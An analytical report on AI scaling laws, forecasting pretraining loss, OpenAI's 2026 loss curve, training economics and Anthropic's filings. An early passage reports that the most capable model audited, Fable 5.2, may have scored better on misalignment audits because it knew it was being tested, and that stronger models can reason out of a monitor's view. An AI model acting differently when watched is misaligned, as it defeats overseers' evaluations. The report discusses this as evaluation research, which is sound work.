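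Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most important limitation of loss for forecasting is that it doesn't measure the capability RL adds. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a limit on loss would block OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3.

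Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure once it becomes a limit, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Each could make the loss look worse without weakening the model after RL. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would barely hurt a company's business, whereas getting a lower capability score would require it to make its product worse or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite.

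A company has no reason to deceive itself this way on purpose, but it can do so by accident if it changes its tokenizer, test text or learning-rate schedule between the small runs and the large one. The measured loss can then change for reasons unrelated to capability.

Kaplan's remaining objection concerns safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, he expects them to train smaller bases with much heavier RL, and perhaps to move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because intense RL amplifies any flaw in how the company scores the model's behaviour. As evidence, he cites automated audits of the four Claude models that entered post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable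 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. He accepts that stronger bases are harder to monitor because they can do more reasoning without writing it down, but he expects the monitoring models to improve too.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both treat loss as a good measure of the pretrained base model. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning, but would also measure how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements", and he names advances outside pretraining as one of its weaknesses.

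It is still unclear how much further post-training can improve models without a better base. Larsen and colleagues share this uncertainty, but they consider it plausible that today's bases are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a company could gain a great deal without a larger pretraining run. But if Pachocki is right that post-training mostly harnesses what a model learned in pretraining, RL on the same base should eventually bring smaller and smaller gains, and the larger run would become worth paying for again.

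### Forecasting the finished model

A company can forecast how the pretrained base of a larger model will perform on average across many tasks by following the two steps that Gadre's team used, with curves fitted to its own earlier, smaller models. It should keep the tokens, test text and training schedule the same throughout. The forecast will be less reliable for any single task, and least reliable for long tasks that the smaller models never complete.

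The company has to forecast the effect of later training separately, because γ doesn't measure it. Past gains at nearly constant loss were 10.5 points in eight months for Claude Sonnet and 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. These gains are large compared with the 10 points that separated GPT-4.5 from GPT-4o, so an error in forecasting them can easily outweigh the whole benefit of a larger base model. RL also has scaling curves, but they measure task success and have different constants.

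Adding the two forecasts together could also be wrong. A better base model may learn more from the same RL, which would make the larger pretraining run worth more than the base model's own scores suggest. Or RL may already teach the skills that the larger base model would have had, which would make the run worth less. A company can test this before it commits the money by giving several smaller base models with different losses the same later training and comparing the finished models. If the gap between them widens after RL, that favors the larger run. If it narrows, the company may do better to spend the money on RL.

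## How well have scaling laws forecast actual frontier models?

Developers have predicted the loss of several large models from runs with hundreds or thousands of times less compute, and the published predictions were accurate. Predicting when a model will reach a given loss is much harder. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's trend over the previous three years implied that it would reach a loss of 0.76 in about 2032, but it reached that loss before the end of November 2026.

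A scaling law can forecast the approximate loss if a company trains a given model by a given method with a given amount of compute. Forecasting when the company will reach that loss also requires predicting how fast its compute will grow and how quickly its methods will improve, which a scaling law doesn't do.

### Forecasts for planned runs

The best-known case is GPT-4. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes fitting a power law with a floor, L = E + A / C^γ, to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, and without using any partial results, it predicted GPT-4's final loss on text from its own codebase that was not in the training data. The actual loss lay on the fitted curve. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the largest of the small models would have needed about 2 × 10²¹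 FLOP, which would cost less than $3,000 in chip time at $2 per H100-hour.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used training runs of up to 10²² FLOP to plan its largest Llama 3 model. From these runs, Meta estimated that the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. The model it trained had 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta also forecast the model's loss on the correct answers to a set of school science questions and converted that into a predicted test score, which was slightly lower than the actual score. It did not publish a forecast of the final training loss.

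| Target run | Compute of the target | Ratio to the largest run in the fit | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (outside estimate) | at least 10,000 | On the curve, no figure for the error |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,800 | Score slightly underestimated |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B (2024) | about 8 × 10²³ FLOP | about 1,000 | Close to the curve, no figure for the error |
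| Marin's largest Delphi run (2026) | 10²³ FLOP | about 300 | Loss within 0.2% |

Marin's forecast is the most convincing of these because the project registered it in advance and reported a numerical error. Its run is also the smallest in the table. The frontier companies have become more secretive since GPT-4. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which suggests that Anthropic makes such forecasts, but he gives no error for them.

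Published cases probably make the method look better than it is, since a company has little reason to publicise a forecast that failed. Even a small forecast error can matter when a company is deciding whether to train a larger model. Suppose it forecasts the loss of a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from small runs, the largest of which used 10,000 times less compute. Under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss falls from 2.25 in that small run to 1.90 in the large one. An error of 1%, or 0.019, would be hard to see on a graph of that fall. But the next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.028, so the same error is about two thirds of the improvement the company would be paying for.

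### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of its own code. Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. overfeed.news lists the values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began producing new mathematics. The other values are those Anthropic plotted in its reply.

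| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| Model that began producing new mathematics | – | about 0.76 |

The curve is nearly flat for almost three years after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and thinks the new improvement began with GPT-5.3. Even GPT-5.5 only roughly equalled GPT-4.5.

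Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at METR, fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an internal OpenAI model that appears on the same graph. METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

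The ratio is so uncertain mainly because the old trend is hard to estimate. Most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.004 a year, and relative to that rate the acceleration would be nearly fortyfold. The slow decline also partly reflects what OpenAI chose to release, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 seem to share much the same base model. A graph by release date doesn't show whether a company tried and failed to train a better base model or used its compute for something else.

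### Can the exponent account for the break?

In a scaling law for a fixed method, E, A and γ are constants, so compute is the only thing that can change the loss. If compute grows by a factor g each year, differentiating the law gives the speed of the fall:

Fall in loss per year = γ × ln(g) × (L − E)

If γ is between 0.15 and 0.18 and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the industry's range, a developer removes 20% to 24% of the reducible loss each year. The loss can fall faster than that only if ln(g) rises, because the reducible loss, L − E, shrinks as training improves.

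The constants fitted to Chinchilla's data are no use for OpenAI's curve. Their floor is 1.69 or 1.82, depending on the fit, and GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code was already about half of that. Code is more predictable than web text, and the two companies cut text into tokens differently. The exponent may differ as well. Fortunately γ and E both cancel when one compares the speed before the break with the speed just after it. If the fall becomes 7.1 times as fast, ln(g) must become 7.1 times as large, so the new growth factor is the old one raised to the power 7.1:

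| Yearly growth in compute before the break | Needed after it, if loss falls 4 times as fast | 7.1 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 18-fold | 58-fold |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 140-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 4.5-fold | 410-fold | 43,000-fold | 3.4 million-fold |

These figures are slightly too low because the reducible loss keeps shrinking after the break. An ordinary increase in OpenAI's pretraining compute could explain most of the new speed if that compute had hardly been growing before, but no budget would be large enough to explain it if the compute had been growing at the industry's rate.

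The Chinchilla exponent, though it should be applied here with caution, leads to the same conclusion. If loss falls by 0.022 a year while compute grows 4.5-fold annually, the implied reducible loss is only 0.08 to 0.10. OpenAI's losses in those years were around 0.90, so the floor would be about 0.80 to 0.82. OpenAI has since reached 0.76, below that floor. If compute grows 1.5-fold annually instead, the implied floor is 0.54 to 0.60, which is consistent with 0.76.

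GPT-4.5 is evidence that the explanation isn't only that OpenAI stopped scaling for a few years and then started again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access to the model, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's, yet the loss fell by only 0.034, to 0.876. Each further tenfold increase would lower the loss by less, whatever the exponent, so reaching 0.76 would take at least 3.4 more of them, or about 2,600 times GPT-4.5's compute. If GPT-4.5 used around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that would cost roughly $700 billion at $2 per GPU-hour.

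The result depends heavily on Karpathy's factor of ten. If GPT-4.5 used only three times GPT-4's compute, the same reasoning gives about 42 times GPT-4.5's compute, which is expensive but not absurd. GPT-4.5 may also have been a poor run, with a higher loss than expected for its compute. If so, part of the later improvement came from fixing whatever went wrong, which would also count as a change of method under a fixed-method law.

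Most likely, OpenAI changed its methods a good deal and also used more compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly thinks that a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

### How a new method moves the curve

The simplest kind of improvement works equally well at every scale. Suppose a new method needs only a third of the compute to reach any given loss, a compute multiplier of three. The law becomes:

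L = E + A / (3C)^γ

On logarithmic axes, the line for the reducible loss moves down but keeps its slope, because the exponent is unchanged. With γ between 0.15 and 0.18, the reducible loss falls by 15% to 18%. A company that had extended its old curve would therefore have predicted too high a loss for every model trained by the new method.

Other methods help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the multiplier M grows as a power of compute between those two points, then:

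M ∝ C^δ, with δ = log₁₀(4 / 1.1) / 5 ≈ 0.11

L − E ∝ (M × C)^−γ ∝ C^−γ(1 + δ)

The new exponent is 11% higher than the old one, so 0.154 becomes 0.171 and 0.178 becomes 0.198. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the multiplier would be 6.7 if the pattern held that far.

This matters to a company that tests its ideas on small models. The method in the example saves 9% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, which a busy team might well ignore, but 85% at 10²⁷. According to Davidson, some methods do harm at small scales. A company can find such methods only by testing at several sizes and comparing the slopes.

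It also explains how forecasts for single runs can succeed while the trend over time fails to hold. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from small models trained with the same method, so the fitted curve already included any advantage of that method, even one that grew with scale. A company that adopts a new method has to train a new set of small models before it can forecast again. These cost little compared with the final run, but nobody can train them for a method that doesn't exist yet.

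### Doubts about the curve

Toby Ord, who described the scaling paradox of poor returns from compute, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI concedes the amount of held-out code is small. The small sample matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because every model had to predict the same code. If that code is unusually easy or hard, it is so for all of them. But the sample could still be unrepresentative in a way that favours the newer models.

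The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, is another possible problem. OpenAI switched to one with about twice as many distinct tokens for GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale, and the apparently flat stretch would actually be a fall of 0.05. That would make the old trend steeper and the acceleration smaller. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have caused a drop that began in 2026.

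Ord also objected that developers have been training recent models with more emphasis on code, so a loss measured on code may fall faster than the models improve in general. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. They have 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only text newer than any of the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and he concluded that the emphasis on code doesn't matter much.

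This is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI. When models differ in size more than a hundredfold, the large ones will predict nearly everything better than the small ones, and that alone produces a strong correlation. One company could still have shifted its training towards code in a given year. Ivanov also found weaker correlations between individual datasets than between his three mixes. Raschka reads the curve as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but he also says some of the gains may come from, for example, the amount of code in the training text. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

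The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the measurements but argues that the break mostly reflects OpenAI clearing a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's breakpoint falls. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time to fix the problems, apply the accumulated research and scale up in a few overlapping steps, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

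The backlog explanation fits the calculation above quite well, since only a company whose pretraining had nearly stalled could speed up so much. Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, gives it some further support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

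The rate of improvement in the Anthropic figures also depends heavily on which models are compared. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250, or about 0.015 a year. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell at about 0.03 a year, twice as fast. Replacing Fable 5.2 with the internal model from November gives 0.06 a year, four times the earlier rate. A comparison of so few points is crude, but mixing internal and released models exaggerates the speed because an internal model is at an earlier stage than a released one.

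Mowshowitz sees the same OpenAI curve as further reason to believe that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. If so, a planner can extend the steep line. But if gw is right that OpenAI has used up its backlog, the line should soon become less steep.

The general capability indices show no break in early 2026, which seems to count against a real acceleration. METR staff suggested an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that had less review than METR's reports. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between improving this skill and improving base models. The indices reflect both kinds of progress because they let a model write as much as is useful, so a shift from one to the other may not show up in them. If this hypothesis is right, the break in the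 loss curve is real, but the finished models are not suddenly improving seven times as fast.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Release dates can't decide between these accounts, but OpenAI has the figures that could. The most useful would be the training compute of each model, so that one could plot loss against FLOP. The accounts predict different positions for the 2026 models on that graph:

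| Explanation | The 2026 models compared with the old curve |
|---|---|
| More compute, same method | On the curve, further to the right |
| A method that helps equally at every scale | Below it, with the same slope |
| A method that helps large runs more | Below it, with a steeper slope |
| More code in the training text | Below it for code, close to it for prose |
| A repaired fault in earlier large runs | On the curve from older small runs, while GPT-4.5 lies above it |

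To identify a backlog, OpenAI would need to provide not only compute figures but also the dates when it found each improvement and first used it in a large run. If it made most of the discoveries in 2024 and 2025, research progressed more steadily than the loss curve suggests. The small runs that OpenAI presumably trained before each large model would also help, because they show the slope of each method separately.

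### From a loss to a date

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76 in November 2026, METR's steep line reaches that range in April or May 2027, while the line for 2022 to 2025 reaches it between August 2029 and July 2030. METR puts the new speed at four to ten times the old one, so even if the acceleration lasts, reaching the range could take from three to eleven months. OpenAI's newest internal model is below GPT-6.2 on the graph, so it may already be partway there.

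A straight-line forecast is doubtful in any case. With the lowest reducible loss that the slow-growth example allows, the floor is about 0.60. If loss fell by 0.156 for one more year, a model at 0.76 would almost exactly reach that floor, and no amount of compute could achieve that with the same method. The steep trend can continue for long only if OpenAI keeps finding better methods or the true floor is much lower.

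OpenAI's own outlook also depends on discoveries. According to overfeed.news, the company thinks it "could conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. On OpenAI's curve, discoveries seem to have mattered more than the exponent, but they are harder to forecast. A company can budget for ten times the compute and use small runs to estimate the resulting loss within a few weeks, but it can't similarly estimate when its researchers will have their next good idea.

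## When does a larger run pay for itself?

A larger run pays for itself if the better model's extra gross profit while it is on sale exceeds the extra cost of training. Assuming a 50% gross margin, moving from a $140 million run to a $1.4 billion run takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to break even. Whether the larger run pays for itself often depends on how much customers will pay for a lower loss, which a scaling law doesn't measure. It rarely depends on whether γ is 0.154 or 0.178.

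### The break-even condition

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly inference. The gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. A larger run pays if:

Extra revenue per month × gross margin × months on sale > extra cost of the run

On H100s at $2 an hour, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.26 billion more. With a 50% margin and nine months of sales:

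$1.26 billion / 0.5 = $2.52 billion of extra revenue

$2.52 billion / 9 = $280 million a month

A larger run pays for itself only through revenue that the company would not have earned with the smaller model. A customer who moves to the new model and pays the same as before adds nothing, unless they would otherwise have left for a rival, in which case their whole payment counts. Competition can therefore justify a run that would not pay for itself at a company without rivals.

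A larger business can pay for a larger run with a smaller percentage increase in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so it would need 5% more revenue. MiniMax would need extra revenue every month nearly equal to what it spent in the first nine months of 2025.

### The exponent and the value of a lower loss

The extra revenue from a larger run is the fall in loss multiplied by the revenue per unit of that fall. Suppose a company has a 10²⁶-FLOP model with a reducible loss of 0.063, as in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.0188 if γ is 0.154 and by 0.0212 if γ is 0.178. The table shows the profit after subtracting the extra $1.26 billion cost, using invented figures for how much revenue a lower loss brings in.

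| Extra revenue per 0.01 of loss, over nine months | Profit if γ = 0.154 | Profit if γ = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | −$0.79 billion | −$0.73 billion |
| $1.0 billion | −$0.32 billion | −$0.20 billion |
| $1.25 billion | −$0.08 billion | +$0.06 billion |
| $2.0 billion | +$0.62 billion | +$0.86 billion |
| $4.0 billion | +$2.50 billion | +$2.98 billion |

The choice of exponent affects whether the larger run pays for itself only if each hundredth of a point brings in between $1.19 billion and $1.34 billion in revenue. Under either exponent, the run loses money at $1 billion per hundredth and pays for itself at $2 billion.

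Switching between the two complete fits changes the break-even value more than changing the exponent alone. For the larger run to pay for itself, each 0.01 reduction in loss must bring in $1.2 billion under the refit but $0.79 billion under the original Chinchilla fit, which predicts a larger fall in loss despite its lower exponent.

The revenue per hundredth is hard to estimate from past models. The capability score rose by 3.6 points per hundredth from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, but by 110 per hundredth from GPT-4o to o3, where later training produced most of the gain. The second ratio is about thirty times the first, and a revenue estimate would also require converting capability into sales.

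### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

A larger run can also lower the gross margin. Under the refit, the best model for 10²⁷ FLOP has about 3.3 trillion parameters, compared with 1.0 trillion for 10²⁶, so each token takes 3.3 times as much arithmetic to serve. If inference cost half the price of a token with the smaller model, it would cost 1.6 times that price with the larger one. The company would have to charge 3.3 times as much per token to keep the same margin.

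Some customers pay more for a larger model. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 2.5 times the price of Opus 5.5. But a company can reach the same loss by overtraining a smaller model, which means training it on more text than is compute-optimal.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far to take it. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that takes the least compute over its whole life:

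Lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NS

S is the number of tokens the company expects to process for users. At the compute-optimal point, making the model 1% smaller requires about 1% more training text to keep the same loss, so training compute hardly changes, but inference compute falls by 1%. A company that expects any users should therefore choose a somewhat smaller model than the Chinchilla rule gives.

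Each further cut in size requires a larger increase in text. The company should stop when the extra training compute for the next cut equals the inference compute that the cut saves. Setting the derivative of lifetime compute to zero along a curve of equal loss gives:

αA / N^α = (1 + S / 3D) × βB / D^β

Without users, S is zero and this is the Chinchilla condition. If the company serves three times as many tokens as it trains on, the bracket equals 2, which favours a smaller model trained on more text. When S is above zero, no formula gives N and D directly, so Sardana and colleagues solved for them numerically with the original Chinchilla constants.

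"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer cuts inference from 5.2 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. The longer training adds about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total for training and inference. If the developer instead wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

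At the frontier, the same method and the refit imply that a model half the size of the best 10²⁶-FLOP model needs 2.5 times the text and 26% more training compute to match its loss. At $2 an hour, the extra training costs about $36 million. After serving about 26 trillion tokens, the smaller model has saved more compute than its extra training used.

Anthropic has almost certainly served far more than that, although it doesn't publish token volumes, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Its usage-based revenue was $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Even if customers had paid Fable's $50 per million for every token, they would have bought more than 500 trillion tokens across all its models. Under the refit, the model that could serve 500 trillion tokens at the 10²⁶-FLOP model's loss with the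 least lifetime compute has about 0.35 trillion parameters and is trained on 95 trillion tokens. It takes twice as much compute to train as the 10²⁶-FLOP model, but halves lifetime compute.

That calculation probably overstates the benefit of overtraining. It assumes the company can find 95 trillion good tokens, and it uses a curve fitted mostly to models with far fewer tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling across that range, though only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. But curves fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of very long training.

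Their results also suggest that γ remains useful to a company that overtrains. As compute grew, the loss fell at a similar rate for every fixed ratio from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter. The company's harder problem is forecasting demand before it chooses the model's size. If too few people use the model, the savings on inference won't cover the extra cost of training it for longer.

### Hao and Merrill's model of the profit-maximising company

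The break-even examples take revenue as given. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive it from a model of demand. A company with no competitors chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t that it sells. These equations give its price per token, the quality of its model and its costs:

p = ω × f(q) − δt

q = min(a × n^α, b × d^β)

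Cost = (6nd + 2nt) / H

The price rises with quality q and falls as the company sells more tokens. The constant ω sets how much customers will pay, and δ sets how quickly the price falls with sales. H is hardware efficiency, in FLOP per dollar, and a and b describe how well the training method uses parameters and data. The "min" means that quality depends on whichever of these two inputs is scarcer, so making the model bigger doesn't help if data is the scarcer one.

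The function f comes from an assumption about customers. Each has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them, and the density of customers at a minimum of q falls as 1 / q^(1+g). This gives:

f(q) = (1 − q^−g) / g, or ln q if g = 0

This report writes the demand exponent as g, instead of Hao and Merrill's γ, to avoid confusion with the unrelated scaling-law exponent. If g is −1, each equal step in quality adds the same number of customers. If g is 0, each equal *percentage* rise in quality does. If g is positive, new customers run out and the price approaches a ceiling. Hao and Merrill exclude values below −1, where each step would add more customers than the one before.

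For any given model, the best number of tokens to sell leaves this profit:

Profit = (ω × f(q) − 2n / H)² / 4δ − 6nd / H

The first term is gross profit. It contains a square because a better model lets the company both charge more per token and sell more tokens. The second term is the cost of training, so the equation is a break-even condition that accounts for demand.

If the company can get all the text it needs and is limited by compute, cheaper computing makes a larger run worthwhile. With g at 0, Hao and Merrill prove that the best model size and amount of data grow at most in proportion to H. If H doubles and model size and data both double, the run takes four times the FLOP at half the price per FLOP, so spending doubles. With g at −1 and α at 0.3, spending could grow as fast as H^1.86.

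When data is the limit and only D tokens exist, the best model size depends on D and the training method, and no longer on the hardware. If α and β are equal, spending is then proportional to D² / H. Better chips reduce the budget because the company trains the same model for less money.

Hao and Merrill compare the compute-limited case with trends that Epoch AI reported in May 2026. Each year, training compute was growing fivefold, hardware efficiency 1.37-fold, and the efficiency of training methods threefold. At g = 0, their bound on optimal compute growth is 4.11-fold a year, so they conclude that fivefold growth is too fast. Fivefold growth fits the bound if g is about −0.77 or lower. If data were the limit, or if hardware stopped improving while compute kept growing fivefold a year, companies would be overspending at every value of g that Hao and Merrill allow.

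The published comparison mixes units, because it compares a bound of 4.11 on growth in spending with a fivefold trend in FLOP. Hardware delivers 1.37 times as many FLOP per dollar each year, so fivefold growth in FLOP takes 3.65-fold growth in spending, which is within the bound at g = 0. The comparison therefore doesn't show that companies spend too much.

The bounds are also loose, as Hao and Merrill suspect. If one leaves out the cost of inference and solves for the best run directly, training compute for g between −1 and 0 grows in proportion to:

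(H × a^(−2g))^(1 / (1 + αg))

Fivefold growth is then optimal when g is about −0.82. At g = 0, spending in dollars should rise only with the logarithm of quality, so barely at all. The paper's main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction. In this model, the present growth in compute makes sense only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

### How realistic is the demand in this model?

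The demand exponent matters more than the scaling-law exponent. Hao and Merrill suggest that quality could be one divided by the reducible loss. Quality would then grow as compute to the power γ. The table compares how much the next and previous tenfold increases in compute raise the highest price a customer would pay for a token.

| Demand | Next step relative to the last, γ = 0.154 | γ = 0.178 |
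|---|---|---|
| g = 1, equal value for each equal fall in loss | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| g = 0, equal value for each equal percentage cut in reducible loss | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| g = −1, value in proportion to quality | 1.43 | 1.51 |

Even at g = −1, a run with ten times the compute costs ten times as much but raises gross profit only by a factor of 2.0 to 2.3, before accounting for the higher cost of serving a larger model. With the same chips, methods and market, there is always a size beyond which a larger run loses money.

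Market growth is probably the model's largest omission. The model holds ω and δ constant, so revenue can grow only through better AI models or cheaper computing. Revenue also grows as customers learn to use AI, connect it to their software and tell colleagues about it. If such growth multiplied gross profit by about 3.7 a year, fivefold growth in training compute would be optimal even at g = 0. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, although nobody can say how much of that came from better models.

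It is also doubtful that customers' minimum qualities are spread smoothly. When a task takes 100 steps, a model's success rate can stay near zero for several generations and then rise quickly, so many customers may find a model useful at about the same time. During that rise, g could be below −1, which Hao and Merrill consider unconventional but possible if AI is exceptionally transformative. Before and after the rise, a larger run might win few customers.

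No AI company is a monopolist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a weak period compared with OpenAI. Demand for Claude can evidently weaken even as Claude improves. Competition makes a lead more valuable but shortens the time a company can benefit from it.

The simplification of quality is a weak assumption for the data-limited result in particular, which claims that scarce data and better chips should shrink training budgets. In Hao and Merrill's model, an AI model ten times larger would gain nothing without fresh text, but under the Chinchilla refit it brings most of the possible gain. Overtraining would gain nothing in their model either, yet Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

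### Anthropic's revenue, margins and losses

Anthropic's share-sale documents provide the best evidence of what a frontier company earns. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, reports a nine-month loss of $1.3 billion on one line and $104 billion on another.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
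| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.9 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Operating result | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Revaluation of notes and similar contracts | −72.4 | −21.9 | −94.3 |
| Net result | −80.7 | −23.3 | −104.0 |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. The revaluation comes from convertible notes, which are loans from investors that turn into shares, and is unrelated to training models. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed these investors became worth more. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that under accounting rules the company records this rise as a loss, even though no cash leaves it. The remaining $8.5 billion or so of the net loss also came from items outside its operations. Over the same nine months, the business generated $6.6 billion in cash, according to Sacra.

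It is therefore badly wrong to present the $104 billion as the cost of building AI. The operating result is the relevant figure for judging whether training runs pay for themselves, and it has varied a lot. Anthropic lost $1.7 billion in the first quarter, earned $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third. The third-quarter figure includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

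*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. This excludes the donation charges and share-based pay. Share-based pay uses no cash, but it is still a cost to the other shareholders.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes Anthropic's "compute efficiency" ratio, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute. It was 2.08 in the second quarter and, by Sacra's calculation, 1.72 in the third. These figures are not gross margins. They count compute for research as well as for customers' use, so they understate how profitable it is to run a finished model.

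Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute for customers in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion, which implies a rough gross margin above 80% after the cost of inference. At 80%, the larger run in the example would need only $175 million a month of extra revenue. The true margin is probably lower, because Anthropic also pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces bring in more than 40% of its revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly note that it doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. The estimate is also far above the 40% that the company projected for 2025, perhaps because the definitions differ.

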